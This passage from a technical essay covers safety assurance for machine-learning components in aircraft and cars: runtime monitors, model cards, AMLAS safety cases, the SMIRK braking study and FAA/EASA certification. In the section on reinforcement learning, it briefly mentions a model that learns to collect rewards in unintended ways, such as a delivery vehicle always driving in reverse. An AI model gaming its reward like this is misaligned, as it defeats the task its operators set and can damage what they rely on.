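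Instead of using a network, Boniol and colleagues convert each table of nearly 90 million states into binary decision diagrams, which merge identical branches of a decision tree and reproduce the table's advice exactly. When an exact representation like this is small enough, it is easier to certify than a network with a list of exceptions.

### NASA's runway centreline tracker

Most learned components have no such table. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, describes a more typical case, studied in a flight simulator in 2023. A camera on the wing films the runway, a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, and a simple controller steers the aircraft at a low, constant speed.

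Two networks were available for the job. An analysis tool chose the conditions for each simulated run, which lasted about three minutes, and mapped where each network performed well. With dirt on the lens, one network was better overall but failed when the dirt was in certain places. The other was worse overall but less sensitive to dirt.

He and Schumann turned these maps into rules for a monitor modelled on F3269. One rule permits a switch to the second network if four conditions hold:

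- Centreline tracking is active.
- The second network has not been in use for the last 20 seconds.
- The local time is later than 11:00.
- The image has been blurred beyond a threshold for at least 10 seconds.

The two time conditions prevent chattering. If neither network is adequate, the monitor switches to an assured fallback.

Waiting 10 seconds uses up margin, because at 5 metres per second the aircraft rolls 50 metres in that time, and a heading error of 2 degrees would carry it 1.7 metres sideways. A rule that guards against leaving the runway would have to act faster or include that drift in its threshold. He and Schumann show how to build such a monitor but report no detection or false-alarm rates, so the study does not show how much safer it makes taxiing. The rules also depend on the simulator, so the maps omit any kind of dirt or light that it never produced.

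### The objection that monitors are learned too

The National Academies committee makes the same point about monitors in general. A car that may drive itself only on motorways, by day and in good weather, needs a detector for those conditions. If the detector uses computer vision to recognise fog, it makes mistakes for the same reasons as the vision system it protects.

Novelty detectors can also miss new objects because a network learns only the features it needs for its training task. If a new kind of vehicle differs from known ones in a feature that never varied in the training data, the network represents it as familiar and the detector raises no alarm. Developers can test the detector on new objects held out of training, but the result is valid only if future ones resemble them. The committee finds that nobody can check this assumption before deployment.

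Some monitors are themselves learned. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) trains one that receives the same inputs as the component and predicts the risk in its output. Simple limits can also come from data. For automated valet parking, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, refined the limits on light, fog, rain and speed with decision trees fitted to simulations. Under one resulting rule, a car travelling above 57 kilometres per hour in heavy rain is inside its domain only when visibility is worse than 2.6 kilometres. That is probably an accident of the simulated data, and an engineer reading the rule would catch it, but the same error would stay hidden in a neural network.

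There are several replies:

- Many domain checks need no learning. Position, speed, altitude and time of day come from conventional instruments, and Dario and colleagues point out that engineers can verify and certify rules on such data.
- A monitor of physical limits doesn't have to recognise what is new. A lidar that measures 3 metres to an obstacle gives the same reading for a known scooter and an unknown one.
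- Separate teams can collect the test data for a domain detector. The committee recommends this and considers it easier to justify for domain detectors than for novelty detectors.

The reply about physical limits is the strongest because it makes the assumption unnecessary, but it works only where a conventional sensor can measure the hazard. Lidar, for example, cannot read a "No Entry" sign. For such tasks the objection still applies, and the designer should assume that a learned monitor misses failures at the rate measured on realistic failures, plus a generous allowance for causes that could make both the monitor and the component it checks fail.

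### False alarms and systems with no safe state

Because failures are rare, most alarms are false even with a good monitor. If the component fails once in 1,000 demands, and the monitor catches 99 per cent of failures and wrongly rejects 1 per cent of correct outputs, then ten out of eleven alarms are false. ASTM's 2017 edition warns that nuisance triggers undermine users' confidence and make operations less efficient.

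They can also be dangerous, because each one activates a fallback that may itself fail. Adding up the missed failures, the true alarms in which the fallback fails and the false alarms in which it fails gives:

| Fallback fails | System failure per demand |
|---|---|
| never | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| once in 1,000 uses | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| once in 100 uses | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| once in 10 uses | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |

With the worst of these fallbacks, the system fails more often than the learned component did without a monitor.

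A warehouse truck can stop as its fallback, which is about as reliable as its brakes. Milder responses make false alarms even less disruptive. The National Academies committee suggests that when a car's perception system is uncertain about an object 100 metres ahead, the car should slow down and move closer so that its sensors get a better view. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its fallback must keep it flying by doing a simpler version of the learned component's job. ACAS X can fall back on the older collision avoidance system, but a camera system that finds runways may have no conventional substitute.

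The usual fallback is a pilot, and F3269 allows a person to serve as the recovery function. The monitor's threshold must then allow for that person's reaction time. At an approach speed of 70 metres per second, a pilot who needs 3 seconds to respond travels 210 metres and, on a 3-degree glide path, loses 11 metres of height before acting. The monitor has to raise its alarm at least that much earlier. Below the lowest height from which a pilot could still recover, the coverage rule forbids relying on the learned component at all.

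## Stating the margin and the argument for it

The team that calculates a margin is rarely the one that uses it. A supplier trains and tests a sign detector, an engineer at the aircraft manufacturer builds it into a warning system, and an assessor decides whether the evidence supports approval. The engineer needs figures to design with, and the assessor needs to see how those figures relate to the hazard, usually in a safety case.

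### Data sheets and model cards

The data sheet for an electronic part such as a power transistor lists absolute maximum ratings, such as 150 °C inside the chip, which the designer must never exceed. It separately lists how the part performs in normal operation, usually as minimum, typical and maximum values, each with its test conditions. Derating curves show how a limit falls as conditions get worse. For example, if a transistor may give off 2 watts of heat at 25 °C, and the limit drops by 16 milliwatts for each further degree, the limit at 85 °C is 1.04 watts.

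The nearest equivalent for a trained model is the model card, a short document that researchers, most of them at Google, proposed in 2019. They asked developers to state the model's intended uses, break down its performance by relevant groups and conditions, and list its known limitations. A thorough card would help an engineer a good deal, but many offer only a description of the training data, a few benchmark scores and some general caveats.

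| What the designer needs | Transistor data sheet | Typical model card |
|---|---|---|
| Limits never to exceed | Absolute maximum ratings | Advice on unsuitable uses |
| Performance to rely on | Minimum and maximum values with test conditions | Average score on a benchmark |
| Effect of worse conditions | Derating curves | Sometimes scores for a few subgroups |
| Confidence in the figures | The maker guarantees the limits | Rarely a confidence level |
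| Which item the figures describe | Part number and revision | Model name, sometimes a version |

A benchmark score resembles the "typical" column of a data sheet, which careful designers don't rely on because many parts do worse.

The derating curve is the hardest entry to supply, because rain and glare have no agreed unit. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) prefer quantities that are meaningful in the application over limits on pixel changes. For instance, dirt on a lens blurs part of the image, so a team can measure how much blur the network tolerates.

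The last row of the table matters because many AI applications depend on models that a third party may update outside the system owner's control, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes. This is like a transistor maker changing the chip but keeping the part number. A useful data sheet for a learned component would therefore identify one frozen version.

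### Assumptions and guarantees

Carmakers already buy parts from suppliers who did not know which vehicle the parts would go into. ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic malfunctions in road vehicles, lets a supplier develop such a part as a "safety element out of context". A microcontroller supplier, for example, writes down what it assumes about the vehicle, including the assurance level and how quickly the surrounding system must react to a fault. The carmaker then checks each assumption against the actual vehicle. If one is false, somebody has to change the part or the vehicle, or show that the difference does no harm.

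Computer scientists call the general form an assume-guarantee contract. It pairs an assumption A with a guarantee G, and a component fulfils it if G holds whenever the component's surroundings satisfy A. When A is false, G need not hold. If a detector assumes that images have at most three pixels of blur, an engineer may connect any camera that guarantees three or less. A new version of the detector may replace the old one if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. A retrained network that scores higher on average but needs brighter light than the old one fails this condition.

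Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, trace the use of contracts for machine learning in automated driving to a 2017 paper by Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann. With a learned component, both halves of the contract are uncertain. If the component fails with probability g while A holds, and A is false without anyone noticing with probability a, then

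P(failure) ≤ a + g

Suppose the supplier of the sign detector guarantees at most one missed sign in 10,000 approaches with a clean lens, and the aircraft taxis with an unnoticed dirty lens on one approach in 5,000. The bound is then 3 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, which exceeds the allowance of 2 × 10⁻⁴ even though the supplier has met its guarantee. Two-thirds of the total comes from the dirty lens, which is the integrator's responsibility. Hawkins and colleagues therefore ask teams to record every key assumption and monitor it in operation. In their example, a car whose pedestrian detector works only in daylight measures the light and hands control to the driver when it is too dark.

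The contract has to state the mix of conditions as well as the permitted ranges. An airline that flies mostly to northern airports could stay inside every range and still see more failures, because it taxis at dusk more often.

### A margin statement for the runway-sign detector

The following statement is an illustration, and nobody has run the tests it describes. It uses the stopping distance and failure allowance from the braking example.

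| Part of the statement | Content |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Distance from a "No Entry" sign at which the system confirms the sign |
| Value | At least 66 metres, which an aircraft needs to stop from 30 knots |
| Probability | Later confirmation, or none, in at most 2 of 10,000 approaches |
| Confidence level | 95 per cent |
| Conditions | Up to 30 knots, dry taxiway, daylight, clean lens, sign visible from 85 metres, the same mix of airports and weather as in the tests |
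| Evidence | 15,000 independent approaches with none late or missed, using the frozen network and the rule of six detections in twelve images |
| Action outside the conditions | The system switches the alert off and tells the crew, who taxi at 15 knots or less |
| Action if the rate looks too high | After five late or missed signs in 10,000 approaches, the airline withdraws the function and the supplier investigates |

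The statement needs two actions because a missed sign sets off no alarm. The airline discovers it afterwards by comparing the aircraft's recorded track with a map of the airport. A component exactly at the limit would average two missed signs in 10,000 approaches, with about a one-in-twenty chance of five or more.

An engineer can now trade the quantities against each other. The system needs to see the sign from a distance of

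R = v · (t + N/f) + v² / (2b)

where v is the taxi speed, t the pilot's reaction time, N the number of images, f the number of images per second and b the braking. With 30 knots, 3 seconds, twelve images at ten per second and 6 metres per second squared, R is 85 metres. Solving for v instead gives a derating table for days when haze shortens the range:

| Sign visible from | Fastest taxi speed, dry | Fastest taxi speed, half the braking |
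|---|---|---|
| 85 m | 30 knots | 25 knots |
| 70 m | 25 knots | 22 knots |
| 60 m | 22 knots | 19 knots |
| 50 m | 19 knots | 17 knots |
| 40 m | 15 knots | 14 knots |

Each row assumes that the failure rate stays within 2 × 10⁻⁴ at that range. A sign 60 metres away in haze may be harder to detect than one 85 metres away in clear air, so the supplier has to test each row before the engineer may use it.

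At 30 knots, each extra image adds 1.5 metres to the range needed, so a rule with 20 images needs 97 metres. A camera with twice the frame rate would cut the range for twelve images to 75 metres, but its images would be even more alike. If errors on the same sign have a correlation of 0.1, the illustrative value from the braking example, then requiring detection in half of an unlimited number of images would still fail at about 3 signs in 1,000, fifteen times the allowance. Slowing down is more dependable than adding images. If the engineer still wants a different confirmation rule, the supplier can test it on the recorded approaches, as long as the team fixes the rule before looking at the results.

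### How engineers read the figures

Few studies appear to test how engineers understand such figures. The closest evidence on model metrics is an experience report, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022), on a Swedish project in which research institutes and companies built SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. Newcomers to the project had trouble with the term "false positive". The object detector draws a box around each pedestrian, and the evaluation counts a detection as correct if the overlap between this box and the true one is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. A network that finds a person but draws the box too small therefore scores a false positive, although braking would be right. The team spent substantial time agreeing on what the metrics meant and recommends internal training. It did not test anyone's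 understanding, so the report does not show how common the mistake is or whether training corrects it.

The evidence on confidence levels is better, though it comes from psychologists. In a 2014 study, Hoekstra and colleagues gave 120 researchers and 442 students six false statements about a 95 per cent confidence interval, and both groups accepted more than three on average. One of the statements was that the true value lies in the interval with a probability of 95 per cent. Engineers trained in reliability may do better, but a supplier would be unwise to assume so. A supplier can easily add a sentence explaining in plain words what the confidence level means.

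### The six stages of AMLAS

An assessor has to judge whether a margin statement gives the right figures and whether the tests support them. The AMLAS guidance, which a group at the University of York wrote for this purpose, has six stages. Each stage ends with an argument pattern, which is a diagram with a claim at the top, supporting claims below it and evidence at the bottom. The developer fills in the patterns, and the completed diagrams form the component's safety case.

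| Stage | What the team does | Example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Takes the component's safety requirements from the system's hazard analysis | Identify pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres |
| 2. Requirements | Translates them into measurable performance and robustness | Boxes at most 10 per cent larger than the smallest that fits the pedestrian |
| 3. Data | Sets data requirements and builds three separate data sets | Check 16,856 combinations of road sign, time of day, weather and obstruction for gaps |
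| 4. Learning | Trains candidate models, records the decisions and selects one | Log why the team chose a detection threshold |
| 5. Verification | Tests or proves properties independently of the developers | Gather more data around isolated points where a model is unsafe |
| 6. Deployment | Integrates the model, tests the system and monitors assumptions | Ignore the disappearance of a pedestrian for a few frames |

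Much of this overlaps with EASA's learning assurance. AMLAS puts more weight on the links between the items, so that an assessor can trace a test result up to a hazard. It also treats verification as an attempt to break the model. The people who collect the verification data look for realistic combinations that ordinary driving rarely produces, such as fog and ice together with an oncoming vehicle on the wrong side of the road, and keep these cases from the developers.

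The guidance assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct, refers developers to standards such as UL 4600 for the rest of the system, and gives no rule for how much evidence is enough. One of its examples has the same weakness as the sign detector calculation, because it relies on a majority of consecutive frames to make up for a pedestrian detector's errors on single frames.

### SMIRK's targets and results

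Borg and colleagues applied all six stages of AMLAS to SMIRK and published the complete safety case, including the code and 185 gigabytes of data. They believed it was the first complete application of AMLAS by people other than its creators.

SMIRK's radar detects objects that the car will hit within four seconds. A neural network with about 7.5 million parameters then uses the camera image to classify each object as a pedestrian or not. A second network, the safety cage, compares the part of the image showing the object with the training data and rejects it if it is too unfamiliar. If the object passes both checks and satisfies some simple rules, the car brakes as hard as it can. Otherwise the driver stays in control.

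The team deliberately limited the operational design domain to a straightforward rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 kilometres per hour, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The top claim is that the pedestrian recognition component satisfies its safety requirements in that domain. The requirements address two hazards, failing to brake for a pedestrian and braking for something else, which the team calls ghost braking. The team rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake but can do nothing about ghost braking.

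An independent team tested the component on 208,884 images that the developers had not used. The images showed a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker, none of whom appeared in the training data.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With the safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | at least 93 % | 96.1 % | 94.4 % |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7 % | 0.18 % | 3.2 % |
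| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | at most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | at most 1 % as written, 3 % in the test report | 0.13 % | 2.3 % |

The detection rates look low partly because the team divided by all images, including those with nobody in them. Among the images that show a pedestrian, the rates are 99.9 and 98.0 per cent. The largest error in a pedestrian's position was 12.8 centimetres, and the limit was 50 centimetres.

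Borg and colleagues' component, with its safety cage, fails one of its requirements as written, although they conclude that it meets them all. The requirements document allows two or more misses in 1 per cent of five-image sequences, and their tables give a rate of 2.3 per cent. The test report compares that rate with 3 per cent instead.

The safety cage nearly eliminates false detections but adds 2,762 missed pedestrians, all within 50 metres. Of these, 2,546 are images of the construction worker. If he appears in about a third of the images at that distance, the component misses him in more than 8 per cent of those, which is above the 7 per cent limit. The training data contained two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so the component probably misses him because of his work clothes. The team examined children separately as the most difficult group and found that the component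 met the limits for them, but didn't examine the worker separately.

The misses also come in clusters. If misses were independent, the measured rate would produce two or more in about 0.4 per cent of five-image sequences. The test found about six times that share. Some of the clustering is by design, because once the safety cage rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it.

The team ran 25 scenarios in the simulator with a pedestrian on a collision course. The car braked at the first opportunity in all of them but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. In the other, braking slowed the car from 11 to about 3 metres per second before impact. Neither collision violates the requirements, because SMIRK's task is to brake when a collision is imminent, which is sometimes too late to prevent it.

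Ghost braking did not occur in 13 scenarios with cones, cubes and similar shapes, or in 13 variations of them. By the rule for failure-free tests, 26 clean trials support an upper bound of only about 11 per cent on the rate of ghost braking, and only if the shapes are representative of what a car would meet. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that nothing appears in the simulator unless a script adds it, so the network has been exposed to very few objects other than pedestrians. All the simulated people also share one radar signature.

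The numerical limits have a weak basis. The 93 per cent comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and two others come from earlier research. The team checked that the limits were achievable but, unlike Pai with the sign detector, did not derive them from a tolerable accident rate. An assessor could therefore accept every result in the table without knowing how many pedestrians the system would fail to protect.

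Borg and colleagues also report that the industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability. The project removed most of the records of who had contributed what and added a warning never to use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

### Components that learn by trial and error

AMLAS was written mainly for models trained on labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own data, so Imrie and colleagues adapted the guidance by replacing the three data sets with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. Developers must also record the reward function, since a model may learn to collect rewards in unintended ways. For example, a delivery vehicle might learn to always drive in reverse and damage its load.

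They demonstrate the method on a simulated vehicle that has to reach a goal without spending too long in unsafe zones or hitting an obstacle:

| Requirement | Internal test, 1,000 runs | Independent test, 500 runs | 250 runs starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in at least 60 % of runs | 60.2 % | 60.8 % | 57.6 % |
| At most 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
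| Hit the obstacle in at most 10 % of runs | 7.6 % | 5.4 % | 7.6 % |

The runs near the obstacle missed two targets, so Imrie and colleagues rightly advise going back to the data stage. A team that had run only random tests would have continued to deployment.

The case also shows what happens without confidence levels. A vehicle with a true success rate of 58 per cent would score 60.2 per cent or better in about one in twelve campaigns of 1,000 runs, so the first result hardly establishes that the vehicle meets the target. The 57.6 per cent result does not prove that it fails either, since a vehicle at exactly 60 per cent would do that badly in about a quarter of repeats of that test. The figures for unsafe zones are averages, but the requirement limits every run, and an average of 15.9 steps is compatible with many runs above 20.

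### Confirmation bias and confidence scores

People who try to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that supports that conclusion. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long criticized safety cases for this reason, and *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) cites her white paper on their limitations. The best-known example is the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer had completed a safety case for the type a year earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the case had missed the key dangers, and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway".

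One response is to calculate how much confidence a case deserves, but the existing methods are unreliable. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) cites a review by Graydon and Holloway of 12 proposals for putting a probability on an argument. The reviewers got implausible results from all 12 by making small changes to the proposals' own examples. A simpler method counts how many of the identified reasons for doubt a team has resolved, so 8|10 means eight out of ten. According to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), this method doesn't specify how much confidence each resolved doubt adds. A team can also improve its score by listing and resolving trivial doubts.

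Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's attempt to answer both criticisms. Wherever possible, they want each claim to follow logically from the claims that support it. For example, a step that lists hazards needs a separate claim, with its own evidence, that the list is complete. If the team can't yet support that claim, it stays in the diagram as a visible gap.

Evidence has to distinguish a true claim from a false one. One measure of this is

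[P(e|c) − P(e|¬c)] / [P(e|c) + P(e|¬c)]

where P(e|c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true and P(e|¬c) the probability if it is false. The result is near 1 for strong evidence and near 0 for worthless evidence. Suppose a good sign detector fails at a tenth of the permitted rate and a bad one just exceeds it. A run of 1,000 approaches without a failure has a probability of 98 per cent for the good detector and 82 per cent for the bad one, which gives 0.09. With 15,000 approaches the probabilities are 74 and 5 per cent, and the measure rises to 0.87. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend rough judgements such as "low" or "high" over numbers like these, since the main benefit comes from asking how a bad system would have performed.

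They also want teams to search for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate, and to record how they dealt with each. In one of their examples, a case claims that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if testers ignore its failures, so the claim has to be that the system passed N tests in a row and had no failures at other times. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* lists personal bias as a possible defeater. A separate team can also write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe and needs only one strong defeater to succeed.

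Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence in the top claim by multiplying the confidence in each supporting claim, provided the supporting claims are independent and the argument is deductive. The result falls quickly as claims are added. Twenty claims at 95 per cent each give 36 per cent, and twenty at 99 per cent give 82 per cent. This method avoids the complicated models that Graydon and Holloway criticised, but the inputs are still personal judgements. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), a later paper on their Assurance 2.0 framework, holds that no single measurement can capture confidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) finds that Assurance 2.0 sets no thresholds for accepting evidence and leaves them to practitioners.

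Few practitioners seem to use Assurance 2.0 so far. Of the 19 people interviewed for the 2024 study of practitioners, all of whom had worked on real assurance cases, no more than two named it as a method. Most relied on reviews by colleagues, checklists and the search for defeaters, and they were wary of numerical scores. Bloomfield and Rushby report some success in training courses and research projects, but they do not compare cases that teams built with and without their method.

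The search for defeaters is still the most persuasive part of the proposal, because it takes little effort and the SMIRK example shows what it can find. A reviewer assigned to refute that safety case could have found, from the published tables alone, the limit that changed from 1 to 3 per cent and the construction worker whom the safety cage kept rejecting.

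## Approval in aviation

A learned component reaches an aircraft as part of a product that needs approval from the FAA in the United States or EASA in the European Union. No authority certifies a neural network on its own. A safety case like SMIRK's would be evidence in the approval process, and the agency would decide whether that evidence satisfies the law.

### From application to finding

The steps are the same for a learned component as for any other equipment:

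1. The company applies for a type certificate (a new aircraft), a supplemental type certificate (a modification) or an authorisation for equipment built to a technical standard order, the FAA's minimum standard for equipment of that kind.
2. The agency and the company settle the certification basis, which is the dated list of rules that the product must meet.
3. If those rules do not cover a novel feature, the agency writes a special condition, which binds the product like a rule.
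4. The two sides agree on the means of compliance, the method for showing that the product meets each rule. For conventional software this is usually DO-178C. The FAA records a new method in an issue paper, and EASA in a certification review item.
5. The company produces the evidence and the agency audits it. Airborne software normally goes through four audits.
6. The agency makes its finding. The other agency can then validate the approval under a US–EU agreement instead of starting again.

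Learned components add work mainly at steps 3 and 4, because no accepted standard covers them yet.

EASA dealt with step 3 in April 2022, after a company proposed to put a neural network in an aircraft system. Its three-page special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), finds the rules for small aeroplanes inadequate on explainability and ethics. It requires the applicant to meet every applicable objective in the first issue of EASA's concept paper, which makes otherwise non-binding guidance binding for the applicant's project. The rule that limits the probability of a failure according to its severity still applies, so the target for a learned component is no easier than for a conventional one.

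The FAA's best-documented case began at step 4. Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to replace a slow algorithm that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins chose a function at assurance level D, the level for minor failure conditions, so that Collins and the FAA could concentrate on the new kinds of evidence. Collins submitted a paper on the network's design, operational design domain, training data, training process and test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out the means of compliance for this function under several technical standard orders.

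Kyle Ford of Collins says in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) that the work took more than a year and that its purpose was to test the certification path. The case was also technically easy. The old algorithm presumably gives a reference answer for any flight, as the lookup table does for collision avoidance, and a pilot can ignore a poor recommendation. A network that looks for aircraft in a camera image has neither advantage.

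### EASA's first proposed rules

Special conditions apply to one project at a time. On 10 November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, its first proposal for general rules on AI.

The proposal follows from the EU's AI Act. Most of the Act does not apply directly to aircraft, but Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that new aviation rules on AI safety components must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These requirements, set out in Chapter III, Section 2, cover risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that other regulated products have to meet them from 2 August 2028. EASA describes the proposal as a set of detailed specifications on "AI trustworthiness" that responds to these requirements.

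EASA classifies systems by how much authority they have. The examples in this table are illustrations, not rulings by the agency:

| Level | Role of the system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps people gather or analyse information | Display that highlights nearby aircraft |
| 1B | Helps people decide | Recommended cruising altitude |
| 2A | Cooperates with people and acts automatically under their oversight | Automatic braking at a "No Entry" sign |
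| 2B | Collaborates with people on a shared task | Assistant that works out a diversion with the pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but people can override it | Cargo drone with a remote supervisor |
| 3B | Decides and acts, and people cannot override it | Drone with no supervisor |

The NPA covers Levels 1 and 2. In *Navigating the Runway*, an article from the aviation training publisher Halldale, Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez says that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035. If so, the Level 2 rules will be ready long before anyone can use them.

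The required assurance depends on both a system's authority and the severity of its errors, so a Level 1 display could need more rigorous development than a Level 2 function if its errors were more dangerous. Under EASA's current guidance, a developer can't claim a lower assurance level for a network merely because it is a small part of a larger system.

EASA applies the same principle to AI tools that people use on the ground. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, it explains that a tool may not need qualification if someone independently verifies all its output. Suppose a network marks possible cracks in photographs of a wing. If an inspector examines every photograph, a crack that the network misses does little harm. If the inspector looks only at the marked photographs, safety depends on the network's miss rate and the tool needs qualification.

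On performance and generalisation, Halldale quotes EASA as requiring organisations to:

- define the operational domain, and show that the training, validation and test data represent it
- keep the data sets independent and traceable, and check their quality
- verify the model's performance and robustness
- set measurable performance indicators and monitor them in service

EASA gives no numbers in its description of these demands. An applicant must still derive the permitted error rate from the safety assessment, much as Pai did for the sign detector, and then choose a statistical method that the agency will accept. The loose theoretical bounds on generalisation are as much of a problem under the NPA as under the concept paper.

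The NPA does not permit components that keep learning in service, so a model update has to go through a controlled change process. EASA also limits how critical the first systems may be. The NPA leaves out Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which EASA first added to its guidance in the proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, seven months later.

The largest omission is the link to the existing rules for each part of aviation. The project's terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 17 sets of rules that the agency intends to amend, from initial airworthiness and air operations to drones, air traffic control and aerodromes. A second proposal is to cover these amendments, and *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2026) reported that it was due in 2026. Comments on the first proposal closed in March. On 10 September AVweb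 reported that the agency had not yet responded to them and that the second proposal was still to come.

### The unfinished industry standard

High-level rules need a detailed standard to go with them. For conventional software, that standard is DO-178C, which the FAA and EASA both accept as a means of compliance. The industry's counterpart for machine learning is ED-324/ARP6983. In 2019 EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, and the American engineering society SAE set up the joint committee that is writing it.

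SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, gives the scope of the standard's first edition. The standard applies to airborne and air traffic systems, and to aircraft with and without a crew. It covers only models that developers train on labelled examples and freeze before use, up to level C in the air and the corresponding levels on the ground. A company must first carry out the usual hazard analysis, and if the result is above level C, it cannot use the standard. The standard leaves information security and human factors to separate documents.

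According to one of the slides, the committee fits models that make errors into a system built for software that should make none by treating a deployed model as correct if it meets a stated performance threshold and incorrect if it doesn't. A sign detector that misses one image in ten is correct if its requirement allows that, so the safety argument depends on whether the threshold was right.

The committee has had trouble finishing ED-324. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE held a consultation from August to mid-September, and SAE planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication for June. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. By October, the committee's page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

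EUROCAE does not explain the latest delay on its page. The most likely causes are the number of comments and the need for agreement between companies and two agencies that want different things from the standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worried mainly about the timetable, because it needs the standard for its own rules. EASA also wants the standard to keep covering both aircraft and air traffic services, and the whole path from the component to the model. The FAA was concerned about the emphasis on process.

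Once published, the standard will become a recognised means of compliance only when the agencies endorse it, and they may attach conditions. EUROCAE does not expect the supporting information and worked use cases until June 2027, so the first companies to apply the standard may have to do so without examples.

### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA chose to learn from applications before writing general guidance. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which AIN's *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024) describes as a 31-page strategy document, sets no certification requirements. The roadmap's seven principles are to work within the existing aviation system, require safety assurance and preferably a safety benefit, avoid personifying AI, distinguish "learned" models from "learning" ones, proceed in small steps, gain experience in lower-risk areas such as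 drones and experimental aircraft, and rely on industry standards.

The first approvals will be for frozen models, which do not change in operation. FAA's *Technical Discipline* (2024), a page on the work of its chief adviser for machine learning, says that traditional design assurance is not enough for systems that keep improving in operation. The FAA will not treat an AI system as a person, so responsibility stays with the people who design it. EASA's terms "human-AI teaming" and "collaboration" fit poorly with that principle, although EASA also requires human oversight at Level 2.

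Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reported at the time that the FAA expected to issue a policy document towards the end of 2024. A year after the roadmap, Bezzecchi and colleagues still described the FAA as working through issue papers, research and technical meetings with industry. The roadmap's most visible result is the Collins issue paper.

The research has moved on to harder cases. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), a US government research report, examines a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft into line with the runway. The report uses Overarching Properties, an alternative to DO-178C in which the developer argues that the intended behaviour is the right one, that the system does what was intended, and that anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm. The last is hard to argue for a neural network because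 nobody can separate the weights that serve the intended behaviour from the rest. According to the report, the approach needs more work before it is robust and practical.

| | EASA | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Order of work | General guidance, then approvals | Approvals of simple functions, then general guidance |
| Instrument for early projects | Special conditions that apply the concept paper | Issue papers for each project |
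| Severity accepted at first | Nothing at level A or B | Starts at level D and moves up |
| Evidence emphasised | Learning process, explainability, human factors, ethics | Measured properties of the deployed model |
| General rules for AI | Proposed in 2025, not final | Existing rules apply |

The FAA's approach is more useful to an engineer who needs a margin, because the agency asks for the model's expected error and the confidence in that figure. EASA gives developers much more guidance on how to produce data that make such a figure believable. A company that wants to sell in both markets has to satisfy both agencies, and Bezzecchi and colleagues advise developing components to the stricter requirement on each point.

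### What the agencies have approved

As of early December 2026, neither the FAA nor EASA has announced approval of a learned component for a function whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. The next table lists the known cases alongside the failure-free testing that the 3/n rule would require for each level.

| Severity | Assurance level | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours for 95 per cent confidence | Known cases |
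|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | Collins altitude function: FAA approved the means of compliance |
| Major | C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | Daedalean's traffic detection: in certification, no approval announced |
| Hazardous | B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | None |
| Catastrophic | A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | None, only research |

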